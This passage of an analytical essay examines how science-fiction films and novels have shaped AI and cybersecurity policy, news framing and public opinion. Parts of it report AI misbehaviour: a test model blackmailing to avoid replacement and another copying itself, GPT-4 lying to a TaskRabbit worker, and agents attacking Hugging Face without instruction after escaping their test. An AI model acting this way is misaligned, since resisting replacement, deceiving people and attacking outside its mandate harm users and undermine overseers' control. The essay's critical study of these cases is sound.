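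According to the journalist Kaplan (2016) in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, Reagan was discussing arms talks with his advisers and 16 members of Congress the next Wednesday when he put down his notes and retold the plot of *WarGames*. He asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could really break into the military's most sensitive computers. Vessey came back a week later and told him that "the problem is much worse than you think."

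Fifteen months later, on 17 September 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which Kaplan calls the first presidential directive on computer security. It made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) the national manager for the security of telecommunications and computer systems. Kaplan writes that this put the agency in charge of every computer in the country, including private ones, but the directive's text, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (White House, 1984), is milder. It calls for the government only to encourage, advise and sometimes assist private companies.

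Kaplan based his account on interviews with participants and on documents in the Reagan Library. Part of it also appears in the Los Angeles Times' *The Reagan Presidency* (1991), in which Reagan sets aside his cue cards and tells several congressmen about the film. "I don't understand these computers very well, but this young man obviously did," he said. The newspaper put the meeting two days after the screening rather than four and did not mention a question to Vessey, so Reagan's retelling of the film is better attested than the question.

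The best evidence connecting Reagan's question to the directive, NSDD-145, is that Donald Latham worked on both. Vessey passed the question to Latham, the Pentagon's liaison with the NSA, who supplied the answer. Kaplan identifies Latham as the directive's main author.

But the government was also revising an older policy. On 7 September 1983, a CIA official filled in a routing sheet for a draft of the directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). He reported that Ken de Graffenreid of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question, and worked from an NSA draft. The official noted that adding computers significantly changed the directive's scope and that the NSA's role was controversial.

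Reagan's question might have prompted the rewrite, or led officials to add computers to one already due. The NSA might also have added computers without his question. The final directive explains that telecommunications and computing had begun to merge, and that foreign nations were already exploiting such systems. Neither the routing sheet nor the directive mentions the film.

Experts had also known about the problem for years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, warned in a 1967 paper that anyone with the right skills could break into a shared network and move around in it. When Lasker and his co-writer, Walter Parkes, asked him if their plot was plausible, he told them that some officers left a connection to the NORAD computer open to work from home at weekends. Ware also sat on the NSA's scientific advisory board and was an old friend of Latham's, so Reagan's question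 and Latham's answer can both be traced partly to him. Kaplan, in *Dark Territory*, points out that the NSA was itself breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, so Latham had good reason to think that other countries could do the same to the United States.

Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer interviewed by MEL Magazine, argues that a Hollywood film got Ware's warning further than years of advising the Pentagon had. The film scholar David Kirby calls it "The WarGames Effect" when scientists advise on frightening films partly to get attention for a problem. It seems most likely that *WarGames* brought a problem specialists already understood to a president who had not been thinking about it, and he asked a question that his staff had to answer.

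Weinberg denies that films shaped Reagan's policy on nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union, on which Reagan had formed his views long before. He accepts that *WarGames* stayed on the president's mind. His denial doesn't conflict with Kaplan's account of computer security, a subject Reagan admitted knowing little about.

According to Bankston, lawmakers also showed clips from the film in committee hearings before passing the first federal anti-hacking provisions in 1984. Hackcurio, a website about hacking in popular culture, describes legislators screening it while they developed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the law later used to convict Robert Tappan Morris. But Congress also considered a real case, that of the 414s, a group of Milwaukee teenagers the FBI caught in 1983 after they broke into computers at institutions such as Sloan-Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. As BRG's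 *Nervous System* recounts, one of them testified before Congress, and his case showed that existing law barely covered what they had done.

In a report of April 1984, a House subcommittee also stressed the need to revise federal guidance on information security, according to testimony by the GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The same subcommittee had opened its hearings the previous September with a clip from *WarGames*, so its pressure for a new policy was not entirely independent of the film.

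NSDD-145 had limited effects. Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, objected to giving a spy agency power over civilian computers, and Congress passed his bill overriding that part of the directive. Kaplan writes that the subject then disappeared from high-level politics for about a dozen years. When it returned under Bill Clinton, senior officials had either forgotten the directive or never heard of it.

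Officials also acted on only half of the story. Reagan asked about intruders, and the directive, NSDD-145, covers interception and unauthorised access. The other half of *WarGames* is about a program that controls weapons and will not stop. That half also had an official source. General James Hartinger, who commanded NORAD, told the writers that the Defense Department was always pressing him to take people out of the loop, and he liked the film's warning against doing so. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the writers, told MEL Magazine that after Reagan saw the film, both superpowers took weapons systems offline and put more humans in the loop. He cited no document or official, and NSDD-145 contains no such rule.

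### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

On 30 October 2023, Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required leading developers to share the results of their safety tests with the government, and told agencies to write guidance on labelling AI-generated content. (Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.)

President Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David one weekend, according to the Associated Press (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly*). The villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and said the president already had concerns about AI and "saw plenty more to worry about."

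Reed's remark is good evidence that Biden saw the film, and fairly good evidence that it worried him. But Reed was joking, and by his own account Biden was already concerned. Within days, Fortune (2023) had turned the remark into a claim that the Entity "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order, which Reed had not said.

Boak and O'Brien describe several other influences. Biden's science advisers and his Cabinet each devoted two meetings to AI. Biden also saw fake images of himself and his dog, and heard how software could copy a voice from three seconds of speech. The possibility of such fakes led him to make labelling a priority. He believed the government had acted too late on social media. The White House had also already obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies. In June, before the film opened in July, he told campaigners in San Francisco to take as long as they needed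 to explain their concerns.

No part of the order has a documented connection to the Entity. The requirement to share safety tests, perhaps the closest match, built on commitments the companies had already made. Reagan's viewing led to a question that a general had to answer, but Reed reported only how Biden felt, and nobody has described a question, a request or a change to the draft that followed Biden's viewing.

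### The "Terminator conundrum"

General Paul Selva was vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest post in the US military. Asked about robotic vehicles at the Brookings Institution on 21 January 2016, he said that the military could already build autonomous ones, and that the harder question was whether to let them attack an enemy. He called the implications for ethics and the laws of war the "terminator conundrum," according to the transcript, Brookings' *Trends in Military Technology and the Future Force* (2016).

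Selva went on to ask how anyone could tell what was in such a machine's "mind", document it and be certain what it would do, a problem that has little to do with Skynet's rebellion. He contrasted the machine with a mine that explodes when it detects a particular sound. Engineers know the consequences of using the mine because they write and test its rules. He was willing to let a weapon learn to recognise a target and then identify one, but a person would have to decide whether to attack.

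Selva discussed the subject again that August at another Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies. *US Won't Use 'Terminator' That Makes Lethal Decisions* (2016) reports that he said humans would always be involved. Garamone (2016), writing for the Pentagon's own news service, opened his report on the talk by suggesting that the idea behind the films might not be so far-fetched. The name "Terminator conundrum" spread quickly, and by October people inside the Pentagon were using it for the problem, according to a press article excerpted by Hot Air (2016). They had not agreed on whether to seek international limits on such weapons.

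The Defense Department had a policy before Selva used the name. Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Selva's own limit on what he would leave to a machine fits that policy, and he defended that limit with arguments about testing and responsibility. The films gave him a memorable name for the question. He said he wanted a public debate, so he had an obvious reason to choose a name that everybody would recognise.

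### Campaigners and *Kill Decision*

People who wanted to ban autonomous weapons had more trouble with the same films. Charli Carpenter studied their campaign in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), using interviews and observations at campaign events. Science fiction gave the campaigners a shared vocabulary, and they called their coalition the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. But they avoided referring to it in serious argument because diplomats might dismiss a treaty on robots as fantasy. At its London launch in April 2013, the campaign used a friendly-looking robot to call for a ban in Parliament Square, which attracted photographers without evoking the Terminator.

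Carpenter's study is especially useful because she watched people decide when to mention fiction and when to leave it out. A campaigner who avoids mentioning *The Terminator* is also responding to it, and a search of speeches for film references would miss this. But she studied how activists presented their case, and did not set out to measure whether the films made any government more willing to support a treaty.

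Daniel Suarez joined this debate with his novel *Kill Decision* (2012), in which someone attacks the United States with swarms of cheap drones that choose their own targets. The drones' behaviour is modelled on that of weaver ants, which the heroine, a scientist, studies. The victims can't easily tell who sent the drones. As in Suarez's talks about bots, the threat is a simple program with a powerful owner.

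He made the same argument in a nonfiction TED talk in June 2013, *The kill decision shouldn't belong to a robot*. He told the audience that he wrote science-fiction thrillers but had come to talk about real weapons, the same precaution Carpenter saw campaigners take. He argued that two problems would push armies toward letting machines decide: drones were recording more video than people could watch, and enemies could jam the radio links to their pilots. He also said autonomous weapons would let a few people wage war anonymously. He called for a treaty banning them and proposed that factories give every military robot a cryptographic identity so that investigators could trace it.

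Suarez's novel did not start the campaign. Academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, three years before *Kill Decision* appeared, and Human Rights Watch published its own case for a ban in November 2012. Suarez used his reputation as a novelist to promote a policy in his talk, but there is no good evidence that the talk changed any government's position.

### *Daemon*'s readers in the technology industry

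*Daemon* reached many people who could have built parts of the system it describes. Besides the bloggers and the Long Now Foundation, its early supporters included Craigslist founder Craig Newmark, who praised the book as a frightening picture of what could go wrong as people came to depend on computer networks.

These readers publicly recommended the book, and the foundation also gave Suarez a platform. None of this shows that they designed anything differently afterward. Many already worked with the kinds of systems Suarez described, which may be why they liked the book. Newmark's praise was also an endorsement, which people write to help a book sell. The readers who asked Suarez whether he wanted them to build the Daemon come closer to showing that the book influenced design, but their question doesn't show that they built anything.

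The most ambitious claim is that *Daemon* inspired decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. A DAO is a group whose members hold money jointly and manage it by rules written in shared code. Members usually vote on a proposal, and if it passes, the program can release the money without a manager's approval. DAOs clearly resemble the darknet in *Freedom™*, where a program also assigns rewards and records each member's standing.

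In a 2013 article, Vitalik Buterin, who later co-founded the Ethereum network on which many decentralised autonomous organisations run, asked whether software could replace a company's managers while people still did its specialised work. This is close to how the Daemon in Suarez's novel treats its recruits. But no known statement by Buterin or another founder of the idea credits the novel, so the claim that it influenced them rests only on similarity.

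DAOs also have well-documented technical origins. In the 1990s the computer scientist Nick Szabo proposed *smart contracts*, agreements that a program carries out, and by the time DAOs appeared, Bitcoin was already running without a company in charge. Someone who knew about both could have come up with the DAO without drawing on fiction. The designs also differ, since DAO members can normally vote on what the organisation does, whereas Sobol's recruits had no say in his original plan.

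Buterin did borrow from science fiction once, for the name "Ethereum". He has said that he found it while browsing a list of fictional elements on Wikipedia, and liked it because it contained "ether", the invisible medium that physicists once thought filled space. The borrowed name is not evidence that fiction influenced the network's design.

Shoch and Hupp took their worm's name from a novel, but only after they had begun their experiments. Selva's conundrum also got its name from fiction, while the policy behind it came from elsewhere. *WarGames* contributed more because it prompted a question from someone who could demand an answer, but Latham could answer within a week only because specialists had been studying the problem for years.

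Such cases are also a poor guide to the influence of a typical story, because people remember the film that led to a directive and forget the others. According to the Los Angeles Times, Reagan spent 183 weekends at Camp David as president and usually watched two films on each, or roughly 360 in total. He saw *Return of the Jedi* two days before *WarGames*, and no known directive resulted from it.

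## How news reports use these stories

Journalists often explain an AI incident by comparing it with a film. How much this could affect public thinking depends partly on how often the news covers loss of control. Three large studies of AI coverage provide a rough estimate of that frequency, though they weren't designed to count references to fiction.

### How often loss of control comes up

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than 3 million articles published by the *New York Times* since January 1986. They kept the paragraphs that mentioned artificial intelligence or robots, a little over 8,000. For each paragraph, three paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated how optimistic it was about AI and recorded which hopes and concerns it expressed.

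Over the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Coverage of AI rose steeply from late 2009, and by the end of the period the share of it that mentioned loss of control was more than three times what it had been in the 1980s. The worry was still uncommon, with 231 mentions in the whole period. Concern that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988 and then declined.

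Fast and Horvitz could not say for certain why coverage rose. They noted that the increase followed advances in neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers that Horvitz had helped to lead. They also trained a program on their newspaper ratings and ran it on Reddit comments about AI from 2010 to 2015. Mentions of loss of control increased there too.

Fast and Horvitz's measure of worry about loss of control depends partly on fiction, however. They defined loss of control as people losing control of powerful AI systems, and gave "Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios" as examples. A worker with those examples in mind might have ticked the box for a paragraph that only joked about the Terminator, and one worker's tick was enough for a paragraph to count. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it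 selected didn't express that concern. Such errors would explain the rise in worry only if jokes about films had become more common, which the study can't rule out.

Fast and Horvitz found that the share of AI articles that dealt with AI in fiction grew over the thirty years. They also looked at the subject keywords that the newspaper attaches to its articles. "Science fiction" was most strongly associated with AI in the early 1990s, long before worry about control became common. But keywords describe what an article is mainly about, so a report on a real system that mentions Skynet once would probably not be tagged "science fiction". Neither measure shows how often reporters used a story to explain a real event.

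Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, compared loss of control with other harms in more recent news. They collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from national news outlets in 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify 16,312 articles that reported at least one harm and to sort the harms into categories. An article could fall into several categories.

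| Category of harm | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy violations and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as relying too much on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as sexual images of real people | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control and human extinction | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

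The existential category contained about 1,180 articles, less than 3% of those collected. It was more common in right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%). Allaham and colleagues concluded that news coverage focused more on harms already happening than on human extinction.

The 7.2% is a rough guide to coverage of loss of control. The category also includes other threats to humanity, and the researchers put their example of an AI causing people to lose control of the financial system under societal harms. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and about a quarter of the harms GPT-4o classified as existential in that sample belonged in other categories. The printed instructions to the model define existential threats as unequal access to AI, apparently because someone copied the wrong definition. The model seems to have relied on the category's name instead, since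 it found nearly all the existential harms in the sample. The data end almost two years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the share may have risen since.

Allaham and colleagues had no category for fiction. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, came closer to measuring it. They analysed 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million posts by verified Twitter users, all from 2018 to 2024, and held 57 interviews with people who worked in AI. A program grouped words that occur in similar contexts into topics. The newspaper topics included one the researchers labelled "Sci-fi Books", with Isaac Asimov's name among its closest words, and another called "Dystopia". The Twitter topics included "Sci-fi Movies", with "terminator" and "robocop" among its closest words.

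These topics show that science fiction is a recognisable part of how people discuss AI, but they don't separate film reviews from news reports that use a film to explain a real system. Anthis and colleagues suggest that one of the most common views of AI is as an advanced, humanlike technology from science fiction, and attribute this to decades of films such as *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina*. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

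Their interviews include a less frightening use of fiction, which a study that searched only for the Terminator would miss. Charles, one of the AI professionals, loved how Captain Kirk in *Star Trek* gives his computer an order and remains its master. He contrasted this with *WALL-E*, in which he saw people as slaves to technology. The humans in *WALL-E* depend so heavily on machines that they can barely walk, which is close to what researchers call passive loss of control.

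### "Skynet Day"

In a 26 July 2026 article about the Hugging Face attack, carried on the website of the Washington news radio station WTOP, the Associated Press called "Skynet Day" "the new shorthand for July 22, 2026", but did not name anyone who had coined or used the phrase. The date is odd because the attack and Hugging Face's announcement of it both came earlier. It marks only the public's alarm, whereas the corresponding date in the *Terminator* films is when Skynet becomes self-aware and starts a war.

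The article refers to many films besides *The Terminator*, and uses them for different purposes.

| Title | What it stands for in the article |
|---|---|
| *The Terminator* and *Terminator 2* | A self-aware military network that attacks humanity, and machines that decide who lives or dies |
| *Aliens* | A creature that learns to use a lift |
| *Jurassic Park* | Dinosaurs that work out how to open a door |
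| *2001: A Space Odyssey* | A computer that reads the astronauts' lips and decides to kill them |
| *The Matrix*, *Ex Machina* and *Minority Report* | The dangers of machines in general |
| *Blade Runner* and the Philip K. Dick novel behind it | What it means to be human in an age of machines |
| *A House of Dynamite* | A film about nuclear weapons that its director meant as a warning |

Two of the scenes meant to convey the shock of the attack are about animals. They are fairly good comparisons, because the animals learn to get past a barrier that people expected to hold them, much as OpenAI's agents did when they reached the internet. In the HAL scene, the computer also intends to kill, and nothing in the agents' records shows such an intention.

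Halfway through its article, the Associated Press cautions that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand", then describes Skynet as a self-aware military network that considers humanity a threat and fights to preserve itself. The article doesn't state which of these features OpenAI's agents lacked, though the investigators didn't publish their account of the agents' reasoning until a month later. It also suggests that James Cameron, who wrote and directed *The Terminator*, probably wasn't trying to warn anyone, since the idea reportedly came to him in a fever dream.

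However, the caution is easy to miss. Near the beginning, the article calls Skynet "more like a forecast" of what happened at Hugging Face, and ends by quoting Cameron, who said in a 2024 video that the Skynet problem "is an actual thing." Someone who read only the opening or remembered only the ending could believe the film had come true.

The article also applies the Skynet comparison to a different problem. Israel's military has used an AI system called Lavender to rank people by how likely they are to be militants, and the article quotes a Reddit user who joked that Skynet had arrived under a pleasant name. The military says its analysts independently check the suggested targets with senior officers. Critics may doubt how careful these checks are, but that concerns people using a system as they intend. In the Hugging Face case, agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack.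 Stricter rules for officers might help with Lavender but would do nothing to prevent that kind of attack.

WTOP's republication is weak evidence that the label had caught on. The Associated Press is a news agency, so other outlets routinely republish its articles word for word. Even a hundred copies would show only that this article was widely published, not that a second journalist had chosen to say "Skynet Day". Better evidence would be reporters using the phrase in their own articles without explaining it.

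### The films that journalists choose

In September 2026, after several AI company insiders had publicly warned about the technology, NPR's *Cineplexity*, a radio segment about films, discussed killer AI. Host Elissa Nadworny's guests were Scott Detrow, an NPR presenter, and Geoff Brumfiel, who reports on AI and nuclear weapons. They talked about the Hugging Face attack and the *Terminator* films, but nobody used the phrase "Skynet Day".

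Detrow took *The Terminator* as a warning that an AI with too much power will seize control and kill people. The film reminded him of the growing use of AI in drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine, although he didn't think AI was anywhere near taking over nuclear silos. When Nadworny played a clip of Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warning that a rogue AI could "utterly dominate us", Detrow thought of *The Matrix*, in which machines took over long ago and most people don't know it. Brumfiel objected that the machines in the film use human bodies as batteries, which makes no sense in physics.

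Brumfiel chose *Ex Machina* (2014), in which a robot wins a young programmer's trust, escapes with his help and leaves him locked in a building to die. Brumfiel was frightened to realise at the end that he had never known what the robot was thinking. He saw the same unpredictability in the Hugging Face attack, where the agents wrote each other strange messages and took their task in a direction nobody had asked for. But he wasn't sure that the world was heading for a *Terminator* scenario "just yet".

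His comparison is more useful than "Skynet Day" because he explained which feature of the film he meant. However, he didn't mention that the robot in *Ex Machina* gives away almost nothing, while OpenAI's agents wrote down much of their reasoning. Investigators who read it could partly reconstruct why the agents had attacked, so although the agents were hard to predict, they were easier to understand afterwards than the robot.

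Five films appear in both the Associated Press article and the NPR discussion: *The Terminator*, *Terminator 2*, *2001*, *The Matrix* and *Ex Machina*. Suarez's *Daemon* appears in neither, nor does any other story about a program that carries out a dead person's plan. The makers in *Ex Machina* and *Blade Runner* do die, but their own creations kill them, and the journalists didn't mention either death. The Associated Press article calls the fear that a machine will break out "Frankensteinian", but this refers to the creature's escape, not to its outliving its maker.

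News reports probably mention these stories rarely, because a comparison saves time only if the audience already knows the story. Two examples are too few to confirm this. *Daemon* was a bestseller but never became a film, so a reporter who mentioned Sobol would have to explain who he is. *Colossus* resembles the July attack more closely than *The Terminator* does, but a reporter would have to explain it too.

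### Did stories about evil AI teach a model to blackmail?

In May 2026, news reports said that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had blamed stories about evil AI for a model's blackmail in tests. Unlike the other influences considered so far, this one would have affected the software directly, through the text it learned from, whether or not the stories changed any reader's mind.

In the best-known of these tests, from 2025, Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 the role of an email assistant at an invented company. The emails showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the person responsible was having an affair. In most runs, the model threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead. Anthropic had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid being replaced. Models from other companies often behaved the same way in a similar test.

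The test measured how often a model made the threat, but it didn't show where the model had learned to do so. A language model first learns to predict an enormous amount of text, including novels, film plots and arguments about rogue computers. Anthropic's claim is about this stage. Developers then train the model further by rewarding some answers. The main rival explanation is that these rewards accidentally encouraged the blackmail. A third possibility is that the emails pointed so clearly toward blackmail that the model just continued the scene.

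Models from several companies made threats, which fits the first explanation fairly well, since the models learn from much of the same internet text. But it also fits the third, because they all received similar emails. Researchers could separate the explanations by testing a model before and after the training stage that uses rewards. A more direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with stories about evil AI and one without.

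A headline that blames evil AI stories can easily mislead readers. They may think an AI blackmailed a real person, when the company, the affair and the threat were all part of a test. They may also take "stories" to mean only novels and films, but models also learn from news reports, essays by researchers who fear AI, and accounts of earlier tests. All of these can describe an AI that resists being shut down, so it would be hard to separate the effect of *The Terminator* from the effect of warnings that something like it could happen.

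Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* describes another way fiction might affect how AI behaves. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab found that people's expectations of a chatbot can influence its replies. Someone who expects it to be manipulative may write to it with suspicion, and its answers then seem to confirm the fear. This influence comes through the user's messages rather than the training text, so it could occur even in a model trained without science fiction.

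### Do the comparisons mislead?

Emilia Javorsky directs the Futures program at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI and other technologies. She told Scientific American that when the institute began discussing AI risk, "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". She objects that the picture gives people the wrong idea of the danger, because they imagine a machine with a "Machiavellian soul" while real systems have no malice. "Every article" is her recollection and probably an exaggeration. But she wants people to take AI risk seriously, so her only obvious reason to object to frightening pictures is that she thinks they mislead.

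The July attack supports her objection, because the agents' records show little hostility. A reader looking for malice would miss the early warnings and the flaws in the test, both of which OpenAI could have acted on.

Amanda Gefter makes a different complaint in *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, an April 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine. She argues that people retell the results of real tests as horror stories and leave out what the researchers did. In one of her examples, the historian Yuval Noah Harari described on television how GPT-4 had hired a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that keeps robots off websites. When the worker asked if it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight.

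Harari presented the plan as GPT-4's own. According to the records Gefter consulted, the researchers had told the model to hire someone, given it a TaskRabbit account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown, and dealt with the worker on its behalf. They also reminded it what to do when it lost track. OpenAI's published account of the test left these details out, so Harari may not have known about them. They make the story much less alarming, though GPT-4 did make up the lie.

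Gefter's other main example is a July 2025 lecture by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. He said that a chatbot facing replacement had copied itself to another computer, and that it really didn't want to be shut down. Gefter traced this to a test in which Apollo Research told the model to achieve its goal "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered. An email in the test also explained how the model could copy itself. When she asked Hinton about it, he said he had relied on a paragraph in an Anthropic document. He argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals people give it.

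The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Gefter that this argument is about 30 years old and mistaken about how intelligence works. A person sent to fetch coffee doesn't start gathering all the world's resources so that nobody can stop them. Gefter suspects that AI companies publish frightening test results because they make good advertising, though that wouldn't affect whether the results are accurate. Details of these tests are easy to get wrong. Four days after Gefter's essay appeared, Quanta Magazine corrected its description of how people had guided the model in the TaskRabbit test.

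In the Hugging Face attack three months later, the agents did not resist being shut down, which is consistent with Mitchell's view that AI systems have no will to live. But nobody had instructed them to attack another company, which weakened another part of her argument, because a dangerous result doesn't always depend on a researcher writing a dramatic prompt. Mitchell had allowed for this when she warned Gefter that a system with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic harm even if it was only playing a role.

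One defence of these comparisons is that a familiar story gives people something to picture when the risk is unfamiliar. The Associated Press observes in its "Skynet Day" article that many people would struggle to imagine machines in charge without films and books. Anthis and colleagues describe frames as a quick way to convey a lot of information. Even Javorsky accepts part of this argument. "You can't mitigate risks that you can't imagine," she told Scientific American. She wants different stories about AI, and her institute sponsors competitions for writers who imagine better futures with it.

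The defence works well for Brumfiel's use of *Ex Machina*, which helps a listener understand why it matters that nobody can predict what an AI will do. It is weaker for "Skynet Day", because the phrase suggests self-awareness and hatred of humanity, both of which the reader has to disregard. A reporter could avoid much of the problem by adding one sentence on how the film resembles the event and another on how it differs.

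But audiences may remember only part of a message. Anthis and colleagues warn that a call to regulate AI because superintelligence is coming can be reduced to the news that superintelligence is coming, which excites investors. Their example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for years that AI could kill everyone and that people should slow its development. Sam Altman has said that Yudkowsky played a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI.

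## Experiments on fiction, frightening frames and views of AI

A randomised experiment could show whether a phrase such as "Skynet Day" changes anyone's mind. Few researchers have run such experiments on science fiction. More have tested short, news-style texts, which fit into a survey more easily than a film or novel.

### Reminders of killer robots

In an early survey on autonomous weapons, Carpenter varied the name of the campaign against them. People were about as likely to support a "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" as a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons". She concluded that the weapons themselves frighten people and that the label adds little.

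Young and Carpenter published a further test in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018, based on their survey of 1,000 Americans. They explain at Good Authority that the phrase "killer robots" again made no significant difference, and that asking half of the sample about films before weapons made none either, except among a small group, the most devoted viewers of science fiction. These viewers were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people were, and their opposition was stronger when the film questions came first.

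The null result for the whole sample is fairly informative. With about 500 people in each half, it makes an average shift of more than a quarter of a standard deviation unlikely. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread.) The result for devoted viewers is much less certain. The order of the questions was random for them too, so the reminder could have caused their stronger opposition. But if they made up a tenth of the sample, each half had only about 50 of them, and chance alone would produce a gap of 0.2 standard deviations or more about one time in three. Half of the respondents also reported their viewing after giving their opinions on weapons, which may have affected which films they remembered.

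Even the firmer result only concerns the effect of reminding people of films. Most people in both groups had probably known about the Terminator for years, so a list of film titles could add little. The experiment therefore can't show what Americans would think of autonomous weapons if the films didn't exist. When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their views, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave ethical or tactical reasons. This suggests that the films aren't the main source of the opposition, though people may not know where their fears came from.

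The political scientist Michael Horowitz, replying to Carpenter on the blog Duck of Minerva (2016), said that public support for these weapons rose in his experiments when he presented them as more necessary. He had changed the apparent reasons for having the weapons, while Carpenter had changed only their name.

### Stories that make robots more acceptable

In a field experiment for *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015), Martina Mara and Markus Appel had 75 people interact with a humanlike robot called Telenoid. Beforehand, some read a short story, some read a leaflet that gave information without a plot, and the rest read nothing. According to OnFiction (2015), a site about the psychology of fiction, those who had read the story found Telenoid less eerie and more appealing than the others did.

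The leaflet makes this a better test, because without it the story might have helped only by telling people what the robot was. But the groups were small, with about 25 people each if they were equal in size. The study also measured first impressions of a robot in the same room, which are quite different from opinions about whether society should develop it.

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues then tested a whole film. They recruited 65 people from social science classes and kept 56, after excluding those who already knew one of the films or missed the follow-up. Most were women, and their average age was 21. Of the 56, 29 had been randomly assigned to watch *Robot and Frank* (2012), about the friendship between an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia and his service robot. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, about journalists who interview a man building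 a time machine. Everyone answered questions about robots that care for elderly people after the film and again online about two weeks later.

The robot film gave viewers a much clearer idea of what such a robot could do. They scored a point higher than the control group on a five-point scale, and the gap was still 0.97 after two weeks. But they were not clearly more willing to use one. They scored 0.16 points higher on another five-point scale measuring willingness, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.34 to 0.66, so the film could have made people noticeably more willing or somewhat less so.

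Appel and colleagues put more weight on an indirect effect. The film raised clarity by 1.00 point. Each extra point of clarity went with 0.38 points more agreement that such robots fitted the viewer's own principles and life, and each point of that agreement went with 0.79 points more willingness. The product of these three numbers, about 0.30, was statistically significant. However, the researchers randomised only the film, so the other two numbers are correlations. Someone who already liked the idea of a robot carer might have scored high on all of the measures.

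The indirect effect of 0.30 is also hard to interpret because the overall effect is 0.16 and may be zero. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of robots may put some viewers off, which would cancel part of the gain. They also say their sample may have been too small to detect an overall change.

The film experiment tested whether narrative transportation, or absorption in a story, explained its results. Viewers were equally absorbed in both films, and the results did not depend on how absorbed they were. This is slight evidence against transportation as the explanation, but a sample of 56 people is too small to settle the question.

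Both experiments used stories in which the robot is fairly benign. Appel and colleagues thought that a film presenting technology as dangerous human hubris might have the opposite effect. The experiments show that "science fiction" is too broad a category to predict which way views will change. A survey that counts *Robot and Frank* and *The Terminator* together when measuring how much science fiction someone watches could miss two effects that cancel out.

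### One sentence or a whole article

The Pandora's box frame is closer to the fear in stories about runaway machines. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested it in a nationally representative online survey of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a definition of AI. One group also read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems (the *social progress* frame). A second group read that it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity" (the Pandora's box frame). A third group read both, and a fourth read neither.

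The researchers paired each of these four texts with each of four image conditions. One group saw no picture, one saw an Amazon smart speaker with Apple's Siri logo, one saw two friendly-looking personal robots, and one saw the Skynet logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the villain of a 2015 *Avengers* film. Everyone then answered three questions, about developing AI, funding AI research and banning AI. The researchers averaged the answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support).

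| Text | Average support for AI (0–4) |
|---|---|
| Social progress | 2.59 |
| Both sentences | 2.55 |
| Neither sentence | 2.50 |
| Pandora's box | 2.41 |

Only the difference between the social progress and Pandora's box groups was statistically significant, at 0.18 points, or 0.17 standard deviations by the researchers' calculation. Compared with no frame, the frightening sentence saying AI might end humanity lowered support for developing AI only slightly, by 0.09 points, which could be due to chance.

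The pictures had no significant effect by themselves either, but they had a slight effect in combination with the texts. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the hopeful sentence with the smart speaker and Siri, and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the frightening sentence with Skynet and Ultron. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that a matching text helped people interpret the picture.

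That gap of about half a point probably exaggerates the effect, because it compares the two most extreme of sixteen groups. With about 120 people in each group, the highest and lowest would typically differ by about 0.3 points even if neither the texts nor the pictures had any effect. But chance would not usually put the extremes in exactly the two groups where one would expect them. A direct test of the Skynet picture with the frightening sentence, in a new and larger sample, would show how much of the gap is real.

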